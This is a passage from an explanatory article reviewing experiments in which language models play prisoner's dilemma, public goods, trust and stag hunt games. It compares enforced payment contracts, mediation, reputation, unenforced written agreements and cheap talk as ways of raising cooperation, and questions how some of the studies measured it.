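Cooperation depended heavily on keeping the same partner. When players changed partners every round but could see what each new partner had done before, the average score was only 0.321. It fell to 0.227 when the record also covered the partner's earlier partners. The theory suggests that this extra information should have helped, because it lets players distinguish partners who defected to punish someone from those who defected for other reasons. The models even cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no history.

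### When better-scoring models spread

The averages so far give each of the six models equal weight. In practice, people might drop a model that earns little and adopt one that earns more. Tewolde and colleagues simulate this with **replicator dynamics**, a procedure from evolutionary game theory in which better-scoring types take up a growing share of a population:

1. Give each model one-sixth of an imaginary population.
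2. Calculate each model's average payoff against that population.
3. Multiply each model's share by e^(0.1 × its average payoff), then rescale the shares so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat with the new shares, for 1,000 steps in all.

When one model earns 1 point more than another, its share relative to the other's grows by about 10.5 per cent in a single step. These gains compound, so a steady lead of 0.1 points multiplies the relative share by about 22,000 over 1,000 steps.

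This procedure raised the average score from 0.587 to 0.992 in the repeated games but lowered it from 0.072 to 0.021 in the one-shot games. In the one-shot games, the defectors exploit GPT-4o until it has almost disappeared, and then they have no model left to exploit. In the repeated games, models that cooperate with each other score higher than models that provoke retaliation, so the models that provoke retaliation die out.

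The mix of models changes but the models themselves don't learn, so 0.992 is the score of a population that has largely lost its poor cooperators. The calculation assumes that users can see which models score best and switch freely, and that nobody builds a new model to exploit the ones that remain. With three games per combination, luck may also have decided some close contests. For two companies that have already chosen their agents, 0.587 is the more realistic baseline.

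### Strategies under a neutral prompt

In *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), Fontana, Pierri and Aiello found that language models of that time were unusually forgiving in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some newer models still seem forgiving when they aren't prompted to be selfish.

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B. For their main results, they asked each model what it would do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, 50 times per question, rather than having it play whole games. They could then work out a strategy from the answers and calculate how it would fare against any opponent. Players got 3 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector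 got 5 and the cooperator got 0. The researchers told the model in the prompt that the final reward was the total number of points, but did not tell it to maximise that total.

Four of the five models cooperated in the first round every time, and Gemini did so in 41 of 50 trials. All five always cooperated after mutual cooperation. They differed mainly in how they responded when either player had defected. GPT-4o always defected in the next round, which is grim trigger based only on the previous round. Claude defected only when it had cooperated and the other player had defected. Even after that outcome, Llama cooperated in 13 of 50 trials.

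The same five models also played each other for ten rounds. When the prompt specified at least ten rounds, all five cooperated in every round. When it specified exactly ten, GPT-5 defected in the last round and the other four still cooperated throughout. Those four either did not identify the advantage of defecting in the last round or did not act on it.

### Twenty-five models over ten announced rounds

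*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, for a total of 826,990 decisions. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. For comparison, Affonso cites a meta-analysis that found a human cooperation rate of about 37 per cent in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas.

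These rates, including Claude's 71.5 per cent, pool ten games, of which four are versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three are public goods games. Most of the games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated the number. It also included the rules, the history of play and a request for a choice, but no goal.

The averages conceal quite different ways of playing, as these percentages for five of the models show:

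| Model | Overall | After the other player cooperated | After the other player defected | In the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 88.7 | 8.8 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54 per cent of cases in round 9 and never in round 10, so it seems to have cooperated for the sake of later rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in more than half of cases in round 10. Affonso suggests that it may value cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that it may just not have applied the reasoning about last rounds. This matters for contracts, because a model that values cooperation might keep an unenforced promise even when breaking it would benefit the model, whereas one that overlooked the gain from defecting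 might start defecting as soon as somebody points it out.

### Why the results disagree

How the models play depends heavily on the instructions in the prompt. When Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" to their prompt, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to defecting almost all the time. CoopEval gives a similar instruction, which helps explain why its one-shot scores are so low.

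But an instruction to maximise points doesn't by itself determine whether a model cooperates. GPT-4o received that instruction in CoopEval's repeated prisoner's dilemma and still averaged 1.75 of the 2 points available from mutual cooperation. The CoopEval prompt stated the chance of another round, mentioned the effect on other players' later decisions, and let GPT-4o reason in writing. Pal and colleagues' basic prompt referred to "several rounds" and required a one-letter answer. Any of these differences could have led GPT-4o to take more account of future rounds in CoopEval.

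Repetition explains another apparent conflict. Gemini 3 Flash defected in CoopEval's one-shot games but cooperated in 56.8 per cent of rounds in Affonso's repeated games. In Affonso's data, it almost never cooperated after a defection (0.3 per cent), and its cooperation fell sharply in the last round. A player that cooperates only when it expects a return would produce the results in both CoopEval and Affonso.

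Opponents also affect how a model plays, which complicates Affonso's comparisons between models. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played each other as well as fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last action. The nine more expensive models played only the fixed strategies, once per combination. As a result, opponents had cooperated in 72 per cent of the rounds Claude Opus 4.6 responded to, but in only 50 per cent of those the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to.

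After the first round, Opus cooperated about 68 per cent of the time and Haiku about 37 per cent. If opponents had cooperated with Opus only half the time and it had responded to them in the same way, a rough calculation from the published response rates puts its rate at about 49 per cent. The gap would then shrink from 31 points to 12. This probably overcorrects, because Opus may have prompted some of its opponents' cooperation by cooperating first. Still, the possible size of the effect makes comparisons of the headline rates unreliable, including those behind Affonso's conclusion that a model's developer is the best predictor of its cooperation. Cooperation rates among OpenAI's models alone ranged from 1.5 to 53.7 per cent.

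The sharpest contradiction between studies concerns Llama 3.3 70B, and the wording and layout of the prompt may explain it. In the study by Pal and colleagues, the model always cooperated after mutual cooperation. In Affonso's study, it cooperated only 14 per cent of the time after the other player had cooperated and 22 per cent of the time after the other player had defected, which makes no strategic sense. Affonso pooled ten games and used more random settings. His supplementary notes also describe a procedure in which the letter that stands for cooperation can change from one round to the next. A weaker model could easily misread a history written this way, so Llama's pattern may reflect confusion rather than strategy.

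Payoffs affect how often some models cooperate. Affonso cites *More at Stake* (2026) for evidence that cooperation varies with the stakes. Pal and colleagues raised the cost of cooperating from 0 to 10 points while keeping the benefit to the other player at 10. GPT-5 cooperated less as the cost rose and defected almost constantly at the top of the range. Claude Sonnet 4 kept the same strategy at every cost below 10.

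Models still differ after all these allowances. GPT-5 Nano cooperated about 2 per cent of the time even after the other player had cooperated, so no change of opponents would have made it look cooperative. One also cannot infer a model's behaviour from that of related models. The full GPT-5 cooperated until the last round in Pal and colleagues' ten-round games, though under a different prompt.

### Famous games and remembered answers

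The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks, so a model may have memorized the right answer instead of calculating it. The rule "defect if the game is played once, reciprocate if it repeats" would produce much of CoopEval's jump from 0.10 to 0.77. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that models do better in this game than in the other dilemmas partly because it is simple or common in training data.

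The results from Tewolde and colleagues don't separate the effect of a game's familiarity from the effect of its size. In repeated play, the models scored higher in the trust game than in the prisoner's dilemma, although Tewolde and colleagues know of no earlier AI experiments with this simultaneous version of the trust game. This version is unfamiliar, but it also has only two players and two actions.

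Pal and colleagues also asked for strategies that base each decision on the last two rounds, a case that has been studied much less. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 still produced strategies that fully cooperate with a copy of themselves and form a Nash equilibrium. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama did not. So at least some models can go beyond the standard case, though Claude's strategies didn't depend on how much a player loses by cooperating, which suggests that it wasn't calculating much there.

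Memory could especially distort tests of contracts, because the original payoff table stays in the prompt when a payment contract is in force. A model that recognises the table and recalls "defect" may keep defecting even after the payments have made cooperation dominant. An experimenter might then blame the contract's wording when the model had never used the new payoffs. Changing the payments until defection is the best action again would help to show whether the model is using them.

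### How much room a contract has

A contract can raise the average score by at most the difference between the baseline and full cooperation. That difference is 0.93 in CoopEval's one-shot games and 0.41 in its repeated games. It is zero in Pal and colleagues' games of at least ten rounds, because all the models already cooperated in every round.

This is a **ceiling effect**. In those ten-round games, a vague promise and a well-enforced payment contract would both end with full cooperation, so they would look equally good. The same ceiling appeared with the models that Huang and colleagues told to maximise the group's total. In such a setting, a contract can still do harm but can show almost no benefit.

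If a prompt lowers the baseline by pushing models towards selfishness, part of the contract's measured benefit comes from undoing the prompt's effect. A fair comparison changes only the contract and keeps the model, prompt, opponents and number of rounds the same. CoopEval comes close to this with its payment contracts, which raised the average one-shot score to 0.80.

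## Experiments with enforced payment contracts in matrix games

By 2024, GPT-4 could write a payment contract that solved the prisoner's dilemma. In *Get It Cooperating*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024) ran one of the earliest experiments in which language models could bind one another to payments. They adapted their contracts from Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues' work with trained agents. They wrote the terms for each game, and the agents chose only the size of the payment.

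### GPT-4 sets the penalty

In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, two shops sell coconuts at either a low or a high price. Each earns $20 if both choose the low price and $10 if both choose the high one. If they choose differently, the shop with the high price earns $30 and the other earns nothing. One shop can propose a contract under which whoever sets the high price must pay the other $X. According to the prompt, a local court will enforce the contract perfectly.

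A shop gains $10 by defecting whatever the other shop does, so any penalty X above $10 makes cooperation dominant. In a sample reply, GPT-4 chose $15, which is large enough. It reasoned that a defector would keep only $15 of the $30, less than the $20 from cooperating. But it also wrongly concluded that the low price would be best even if the other shop rejected the contract. Without a contract, the high price is dominant.

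Yan and colleagues ran this game and a public goods game ten times each with GPT-4 agents, and reported these results:

| Game | Average payoff without contracts | Average payoff with contracts | Gain in total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10 | 30 | 200% |
| Public goods game | 12 | 16.8 | 40% |

The first row doesn't fit the payoffs in the sample prompt, where two shops that cooperate earn $20 each and no combination of prices gives them more than $40 in total. Payments between them can't raise the total to $60. Either the experiment used other payoffs or the table contains an error. With the payoffs in the prompt, moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would raise earnings by 100 per cent. The agents did reach mutual cooperation, in one round on average, so only the size of the gain is in doubt.

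In the public goods game, each player could invest up to $100, and the pot grew by 20 per cent before the players split it equally, so a group gained 20 cents for each dollar invested. The players' earnings therefore imply that the average investment rose from $60 without a contract to $84 with one, or from a normalised score of 0.60 to 0.84. The 40 per cent gain reflects GPT-4's high baseline investment as much as the effect of the contract.

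All players invested the full amount in 80 per cent of the runs with contracts. In one of the other runs, an agent rejected the proposed contracts and kept its money, and the rest gradually followed. Yan and colleagues give two voting rules, which lead to different explanations of this failure. Their main text requires every agent to consent, which would have allowed one agent to block the contract alone. The prompt for the public goods game says that a majority is enough, which would mean that the others could have bound that agent but chose not to.

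The penalty was also harder to set in this game. In a sample reply, GPT-4 proposed that anyone who invested less than $100 should pay $50, which it defended as a substantial amount that wouldn't scare off signatories. The payoff totals imply five players, and in a group of that size, a player who keeps the whole $100 gets only $24 less from the pot. Keeping the money therefore gains the player $76, so a selfish player would keep it and pay the $50. GPT-4 couldn't work this out because the sample prompt doesn't state the number of players.

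Ten runs are also weaker evidence than they seem. Yan and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls how random their replies are, to 0, so some of the runs may have been nearly identical.

Yan and colleagues also tried Harvest, a longer game in which four agents move around a grid and collect apples. Apples grow back faster when there are others nearby, so the agents do better if they leave some. The contract fined any agent who picked an apple from a sparse area. Over five runs, this raised the average reward by 33 per cent, and the apples lasted 18 rounds instead of 13. They then let agents decide whom to contract with and for how many rounds, instead of setting only a single term. The agents did worse with these extra options, although the paper gives no scores for the comparison.

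GPT-4 sometimes accepted restrictions on picking nearby apples and then paid the fine for picking them. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 turned down contracts more often. *FRP-38*, a project summary from Flashbots, which sponsored the experiment, treats this as a sign that GPT-4 is pro-social, but agreeing to a restriction and then paying to break it looks more like poor planning.

### How CoopEval's models make a contract

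CoopEval leaves more decisions to the models. They have to choose which actions to reward or penalise as well as the amounts, so they can reward an action that should be penalised, or the reverse. Each model proposes one whole number per action, which is positive if a player who takes the action receives points and negative if that player gives up points. A program turns the proposals into sentences before the models vote. If all the models sign the winning contract, the prompt repeats the terms before they choose their actions.

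Tewolde and colleagues included the vote because several similar proposals would otherwise create a coordination problem, in which the models all want a contract but sign different ones.

One sample proposal in the paper's appendix gives a player 5 points for choosing A0 and takes 8 for choosing A1. The models receive the second half as "If a player chooses A1, they pay an additional payment of 8 point(s)". In the prisoner's dilemma, where A0 means cooperate, a player who switches from A0 to A1 gives up the 5 points and pays the 8, so the contract works like a penalty of 13, far above the 1 point needed. A lone defector would end with −10 points and a lone cooperator with 13.

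A rival proposal on the same sample ballot takes 6 points from a player for A0 and gives 11 for A1. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would increase the advantage of defecting over cooperating by 17 points. Two players who signed it and defected would still get 1 point each, but a player who cooperated against a defector would end with −17. The appendix doesn't name the models behind these samples, so they can't show how often a model makes such a mistake. They do show that the format allows harmful contracts as well as useful ones, so the only safeguards are the vote and the players' choice whether to sign.

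The format also makes bargaining easier than in most real negotiations. Each action carries the same payment for every player, so the payments cancel when all players choose the same action. A player cannot, for example, propose that both cooperate and the other hand over half a point. In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, the models therefore do not have to bargain over who gets more of the gains from full cooperation.

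### Contracts compared with mediation

Payment contracts raised the average normalised score in the one-shot dilemmas from 0.072 to 0.801, the highest of any mechanism in CoopEval. Mediation was second, at 0.695. Players can let a mediator choose their action, and the mediator's plan depends on how many of them do so. A typical plan for two players is to cooperate if both delegate and defect if only one does. The models propose and vote on mediators in the same way as they do contracts.

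Payments and mediators don't create points, so the average payoff across all the models still reflects what they did in the original game. What it reflects differs from game to game. The following figures come from converting the published averages:

| Game | What the average payoff measures | No mechanism | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Share of choices that were cooperative | 10% | 83% | 84% |
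| Public goods game | Share of players who contributed | 3% | 47% | 88% |
| Traveler's dilemma | Average of the lower price | 2.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Trust game | Share of investors who invested | 9% | 81% | 78% |

The overall lead of 0.106 that contracts have over mediation comes almost entirely from the public goods game. In the other three games, the two mechanisms perform about equally, with mediation slightly ahead in the trust game. The overall gap is therefore little help in choosing between them for a two-player problem.

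Mediation is hard in the public goods game because there are three players. If the mediator contributes only when all three delegate, one player who refuses to delegate stops the other two from cooperating through it. If it also contributes when only two delegate, the third can free-ride on them. A contract needs all three players to sign, but once signed, it gives each player a reason to contribute whatever the others do.

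Tewolde and colleagues found that all players signed the winning contract more reliably than they delegated to the winning mediator. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B in particular often failed to delegate. The models also proposed weaker mediators in this game, especially GPT-4o and GPT-5.2.

The gap closes when better-scoring models take over the population. After replicator dynamics, contracts scored 0.999, mediation 1.000 and repetition 0.992. The advantage of contracts is therefore in getting more cooperation from a mixed group that includes weak models. If users replaced the weak models, the choice of mechanism would hardly matter in these games.

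### Scores above 1

Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged a normalised score of 1.138, where 1 is what each player gets if everyone cooperates. Scores can exceed 1 because a model's payoff under contracts includes payments from other players, which can be large.

Suppose two models have signed a contract with a 6-point penalty for defecting in the prisoner's dilemma:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
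|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 6, −3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | −3, 6 | 1, 1 |

A cooperator who meets a defector ends with 6 points and the defector with −3, for normalised scores of 5 and −4.

Suppose the two players play six separate games under this contract. Player 1 always cooperates, while Player 2 cooperates five times and defects once. Player 1 earns 16 points, an average of 2.67 and a normalised score of 1.67. Player 2 earns 7 points, an average of 1.17 and a normalised score of 0.17. Player 2 cooperated in 83 per cent of the games, but a reader who saw only its score might think it almost always defected. If the penalty were 60, the same behaviour would give Player 1 a normalised score of 10.67 and Player 2 a normalised score of −8.83.

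The average over both players is 0.92 in either case, which matches the 11 cooperative choices out of 12. So under a contract, only the group average can be used as a proxy for the cooperation rate, and in the trust game it reflects only the investor's choices.

### Results by model

These are the models' average scores over the four dilemmas:

| Model | No mechanism | Contracts | Contracts after replicator dynamics |
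|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning | 0.13 | 1.14 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning | 0.09 | 1.06 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

All six models did better with contracts. The Gemini version that had to answer without explanation earned slightly more than the one that could reason. Gemini no longer scored above 1 once better-scoring models had spread. This would be expected if its extra points came from partners who defected and had to pay under the contract, since few such partners were left.

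By contrast, GPT-4o's average payoff in the traveler's dilemma fell from 2.31 to 1.56 as the population changed, below the 2 points each player gets when both name the lowest price. A model that sometimes breaks a contract does worse among partners that all keep it.

Claude's low score comes from one game, the public goods game, where it averaged 0.85 points with contracts and 1.04 without them. No other model scored lower with contracts in any of the four dilemmas. Tewolde and colleagues comment that Claude "can sometimes be overly nice" under contracts.

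The published margins of error suggest that a single repeat produced most of this loss. Claude's margin in the public goods game is 0.624, while the margin for the average of all models is 0.003. The group contributed about the same amount in all three repeats, but the payments between its members must have varied widely.

If the margins are standard errors, which measure how much an average is likely to vary by chance, Claude's figures are consistent with scores of about 1.47 points in two repeats and about −0.40 in the third, a drop of about 1.9. The margins for Qwen and the two versions of Gemini are consistent with gains of about 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 points in one repeat, which together nearly equal Claude's drop. The simplest explanation is that Claude paid large sums to the other three in the same repeat.

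Without a contract, every player in the public goods game gets at least 0.5 points, so free riding by other players can't alone explain Claude's average in that repeat. Claude either signed contracts that charged players for contributing and contributed anyway, or broke contracts with heavy penalties. The comment about niceness suggests that it contributed at a loss. If Claude had averaged 1.47 in all three repeats, its overall score would be about 0.87, slightly above GPT-5.2's.

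One unusual repeat can therefore change the ranking of the models, even though it barely affects the conclusion about contracts. CoopEval sets no upper limit on payments, so a single badly designed contract can outweigh dozens of ordinary games. A cap would make the individual scores easier to compare and limit how much a model could lose by signing a contract it had misread.

### How good the proposals were

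Tewolde and colleagues checked every proposed contract mathematically, including those that lost the vote. They tested whether, with the contract in force, full cooperation would be a Nash equilibrium and cooperating would be weakly dominant for every player.

In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposals made contributing weakly dominant. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81 per cent made cooperating weakly dominant, and most of the rest came from Qwen, whose proposals only made cooperation an equilibrium. In this game, that happens only when the penalty is exactly 1 point, which leaves players indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Qwen seems to have calculated what a defector gains and set the penalty equal to it, when one more point would have made cooperating weakly dominant.

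In the traveler's dilemma, where several payments have to work together, Claude's contracts usually made the highest price an equilibrium but not a dominant choice.

Only one player needs to be able to write a good contract. At least one proposal won every player's approval in 70 to 90 per cent of cases, except in the trust game, where the rate was lower. All players then signed the winning contract at even higher rates. A weak model could vote for a stronger model's proposal and benefit from it, which helps explain how GPT-4o raised its score in all four dilemmas. Its results are weaker evidence about whether two copies of GPT-4o could write a good contract for themselves.

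### Why the trust game is difficult

In the trust game, only half to two-thirds of most models' proposals made full cooperation stable. Claude did best, with 83 per cent. This is difficult partly because the payment has to be more than 10 points instead of more than 1.

A penalty large enough to make the partner share when the investor has invested also makes investing and sharing the better choices in every other case. This is why Tewolde and colleagues found the same range of success whether they checked for an equilibrium or for dominance.

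But some of the proposals that failed the test may have been good ones for the players who wrote them. Suppose that the contract charges 5 points for A1, which means holding back for the investor and keeping the proceeds for the partner:

| | Partner shares | Partner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Investor invests** | 10, 10 | 5, 15 |
| **Investor holds back** | 1, 7 | 4, 4 |

Investing is now the dominant strategy. A partner who expects the investment does better by keeping the proceeds and paying the penalty, so the players end with 5 and 15 points. Both get more than the 4 points each would have had without a contract, and their total is the highest possible. This meets the definition of a mutually advantageous outcome, but the contract still counts as a failure in the test because the partner doesn't choose the cooperative action.

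A self-interested partner should prefer this contract to one that makes sharing dominant, since it pays 15 points instead of 10. Any penalty between 4 and 10 points has the same effect: the investor receives the penalty and the partner keeps the rest of the 20 points. The trust game is therefore the only dilemma in which CoopEval's simple format lets players compete over how to divide the gains.

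That conflict could account for the lower approval rates in this game, because investors and partners would favour different contracts, and for some of the apparently poor proposals. The published success rates don't separate the two roles, so it's unclear whether small penalties came from partners who wanted them or from models that didn't realise they were small. Comparing the proposals each model made as investor and as partner would answer the question.

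About 78 per cent of investors invested under contracts, compared with 89 per cent in the repeated version of the game. In this game, being able to respond to a partner over several rounds increased cooperation more than a contract the players had to design themselves.

### Contracts in the stag hunt

Contracts were least useful in the stag hunt, which Tewolde and colleagues left out of the overall averages. The models averaged 4.33 points out of 5 with contracts and 3.67 without. Every other mechanism did better, including the two versions of reputation that had performed worst in the dilemmas:

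| Mechanism | Average of all models | GPT-4o | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.67 | 3.25 | 3.56 |
| Contracts | 4.33 | 3.53 | 3.53 |
| Mediation | 4.71 | 4.61 | 4.81 |
| Repetition | 4.79 | 4.38 | 4.94 |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 4.89 | 4.83 | 5.00 |
| Reputation, without them | 4.96 | 5.00 | 4.93 |

Qwen did no better with contracts than with no mechanism, and GPT-4o improved only slightly. The other four models averaged between 4.53 and 4.94, so contracts were of some use in this game.

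The players here would hunt the stag without a penalty if each expected the other to do the same. A contract can create that expectation by charging players who hunt the hare, but first somebody has to design it, enough players have to approve it, and both have to sign it. A weak model can make a mistake at any of these steps, and it then has to combine the payoffs from the game and the contract before choosing. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for less capable models to reason about.

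Qwen scored 4.94 with repetition, so it could coordinate when the procedure was simpler. Contracts may therefore stop outperforming other mechanisms in games more complicated than the four dilemmas, because both the terms and their consequences would be harder to work out.

### What the contracts changed

CoopEval gives good evidence that capable models respond to enforced payments. The models had the same selfish objective in one-shot games with and without contracts, and they cooperated much more with contracts in all four dilemmas. A judge model read their explanations and found that they mostly justified their choices by their own payoff and by what a rational opponent would do. Under contracts, they rarely cited trust. Players should reason this way when a payment has made cooperation the profitable choice.

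The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the payments. Models with a contract also proposed terms, saw other players' proposals and learned that everyone had signed. The final prompt then included an instruction to "consider the contract when making your strategy decisions". Each of these could encourage cooperation even if no points were transferred. A control group could go through the same steps and sign a contract that everyone knew would never be applied. The selfish models in Huang and colleagues' test mostly broke such agreements, so the payments likely caused most of the contracts' effect in CoopEval too.

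The wording of CoopEval's contracts never varied. The models wrote numbers, and a program put them into the same sentences each time, so no model could phrase a term vaguely or had to interpret another model's prose. The contracts are structured data for the program that applies them and ordinary English for the models that sign them, so they can't be classed simply as worded or coded. A high score could mean that exact numbers help, that plain standard sentences help, or that neither matters once the payments are certain.

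Tewolde, the lead author, proposes in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the mechanisms' ranking reflects how easily an agent can see what has changed and use it to make a good decision. A contract states the new incentives outright, whereas a reputation record has to be interpreted. The results for the dilemmas fit this explanation, but those for the stag hunt don't, because the models did best there with the supposedly less legible reputation records.

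Researchers could test whether presentation matters by keeping the payments fixed and changing only how the models see them. One group could read the usual sentences describing the payments, while another saw a payoff table with the payments already included. If the second group cooperated more, the first group's failures to cooperate would be partly due to trouble with arithmetic.

Tewolde also cautions that CoopEval compares particular implementations, not whole families of mechanisms. The success of contracts may depend on the proposal and voting procedure, which lets a group discard bad terms before anyone has to sign them. Two agents bargaining in private would have to write acceptable terms without this vote, and a model as weak as GPT-4o might not have a partner who is better at writing them.

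## Experiments with contracts in words that nobody enforces

An unenforced contract gives a self-interested player no reason to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Language models sometimes cooperate anyway, depending on the model, the game and the goal in the prompt.

*Use Your Words* comes closest to a direct test. Schiavone, its only author, marked it as a preprint under review, and there seems to be no peer-reviewed version. The experiment used only two models, two games and three runs of each condition.

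### A contract in five parts

The agents were two versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a standard one and a "Thinking" one that reasons before it answers. They negotiated for three turns, in which each could propose a contract or accept the latest proposal. Another model then summarised the result in a fixed template. Each agent received this summary and the description of the game, then played ten rounds.

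Schiavone based the template on international agreements, including one between the United Nations and Interpol. It has five parts:

- **Synchronization terms** define the parties, the actions and any words the agents might understand differently.
- **Contracted actions** set out who does what in which round.
- **Conditional sharing** sets out how the players will divide their rewards.
- **Disallowed actions** list what counts as a breach.
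- **Commitment** records the agents' pledge and reminds them that they found the deal favourable when they made it.

The sharing part resembles a payment contract, but no program moved any points. The template calls such transfers "notional" and forbids contracts that create new penalties. The payoffs therefore stayed the same with or without a contract:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
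|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

These are CoopEval's payoffs with 1 point subtracted from each, so defecting still gains a player 1 point per round. Over ten rounds, two players who always cooperate score a combined 20 points, and two who always defect score 0.

The agents reached an agreement every time. With a contract, the standard model achieved the maximum joint score of 20, but without one, both agents kept defecting. The reasoning model scored 20 either way, so a contract could not raise its score. Schiavone set the temperature close to zero, which makes the three runs nearly identical. The main result is therefore that one old model changed its behaviour in one game.

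A score of 20 means both players cooperated even in the last round, when nobody could retaliate. The template has a field for the number of rounds, so the agents with contracts probably knew when the game would end. But the reasoning model also cooperated to the end without a contract, so something other than the pledge may explain the cooperation.

### Two ways to share the cash

Schiavone also designed a three-player game called Cash Grab, in which each player either takes or waits. A player who waits gets nothing, and the takers' payoffs depend on how many of them there are:

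| Number of takers | Each taker gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

Taking is weakly dominant, but if all three players take, they all get nothing. They can avoid this by rotating who takes. Over ten rounds, this gives a total of 30 points if one player takes each round, or 40 if two do.

With a contract, both models cooperated from the start, apart from a few lapses, and the groups scored between 25 and 30. They had mostly settled on taking turns alone, the weaker of the two plans. Without a contract, both models struggled to stop everyone taking at once, though the reasoning model eventually discovered turn-taking.

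Taking turns alone also gives players a reason to cheat. When only one player is supposed to take, a second player who also takes gets 2 points instead of 0. When two players are supposed to take, the third gains nothing by joining them, because everybody then gets 0. The better plan, with two players taking, therefore needed no enforcement, even in a single round. The models mostly kept to taking turns alone, which suggests that they were following the text more than calculating their payoffs, although fear of retaliation could have had the same effect.

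The template may have influenced the agents' choice, since one of its sample strategies has the players act in alternating rounds. But one of its sample definitions describes "successful coordination" as exactly two players taking. If the agents read the template as the appendix prints it, they had a strong hint about the better plan and didn't use it.

### How the text could have worked

An unenforced contract can help players coordinate in repeated games by specifying one plan. Many patterns of play can be stable in these games, and each player otherwise has to guess which one the others have in mind.

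The contract's text can also remind a model of its pledge. A model trained to follow instructions may treat the terms in its prompt as instructions and follow them, even if breaking them would earn it more points.

Another possibility is retaliation. The contract defines a breach, so players can tell when to stop cooperating in later rounds. The template explicitly allows strategies that depend on other players' past actions, such as tit-for-tat.

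Schiavone proposes that a contract stores a strategy the agents have already worked out. This would explain why contracts helped only the standard model in the prisoner's dilemma. That model doesn't reason before it answers, so the negotiation may have been its only chance to think the game through in writing.

The template itself may also have encouraged cooperation. It includes "maximize total group score" as a suggested objective and describes improving cooperation as a purpose of contracts. When Huang and colleagues' models were told to maximise the group's total, they cooperated almost completely without any contract. Schiavone's agents may have picked up a similar goal from the template, which agents without a contract had no reason to see.

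Schiavone compared a full contract with no contract, which can't separate these explanations. At least three controls are missing:

| Missing control | What it would test |
|---|---|
| The agents talk for three turns but receive no contract | Whether the conversation is enough |
| The agents receive a neutral text of the same length | Whether any additional text changes their play |
| The agents play only one round | Whether cooperation survives without the threat of retaliation |

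The one-round control matters because repetition alone greatly raised scores in CoopEval.

### What happens when the text is irrelevant

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, ran a test with neutral text on four small open models (Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2), each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Pairs of agents played the prisoner's dilemma and three other games for ten rounds, without being told the number of rounds. In half of the pairs, each agent sent the other a single non-binding sentence before every round.

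The main measure was how often agents changed their action from one round to the next. Messages reduced the average across all four games from 63.8 to 18.9 per cent. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rate fell from 85.2 to 13.1 per cent for Qwen and from 52.3 to 35.5 per cent for Falcon. The share of cooperative choices also rose by 18 to 23 percentage points, depending on the game, and the share of rounds in which both agents cooperated rose by 26 to 30 points.

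But without messages, 91.5 per cent of Qwen's agents across the four games switched actions in every round, even in a game where cooperating is always the best choice. An agent that alternates cooperates half the time for no strategic reason. The messages may have raised cooperation mainly by stopping this alternation, which wouldn't require either agent to keep a promise.

Lorè and colleagues then took histories from the games with messages, replaced only the latest message, and asked the models for their next choice again. For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered the expected rate of switching by 12.9 points compared with no message, while an unrelated text lowered it by 7.4. For Falcon, the reductions were 4.4 points with the real message and 4.8 with the unrelated text. For Gemma and Granite, the latest real message had almost no immediate effect.

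The content of the latest message seems not to have mattered for Falcon, and it accounted for only part of the effect for Qwen. Presenting the unrelated text as if it came from the partner made all four models switch more. A neutral control therefore has to match a contract's apparent source as well as its length. These replays measured switching, so they don't show how much of the rise in cooperation neutral text could produce.

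### Words, numbers and noise in a single round

Exchanging messages did not reliably help larger models in the one-shot game. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Large. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets a penalty of 1 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator gets 5.

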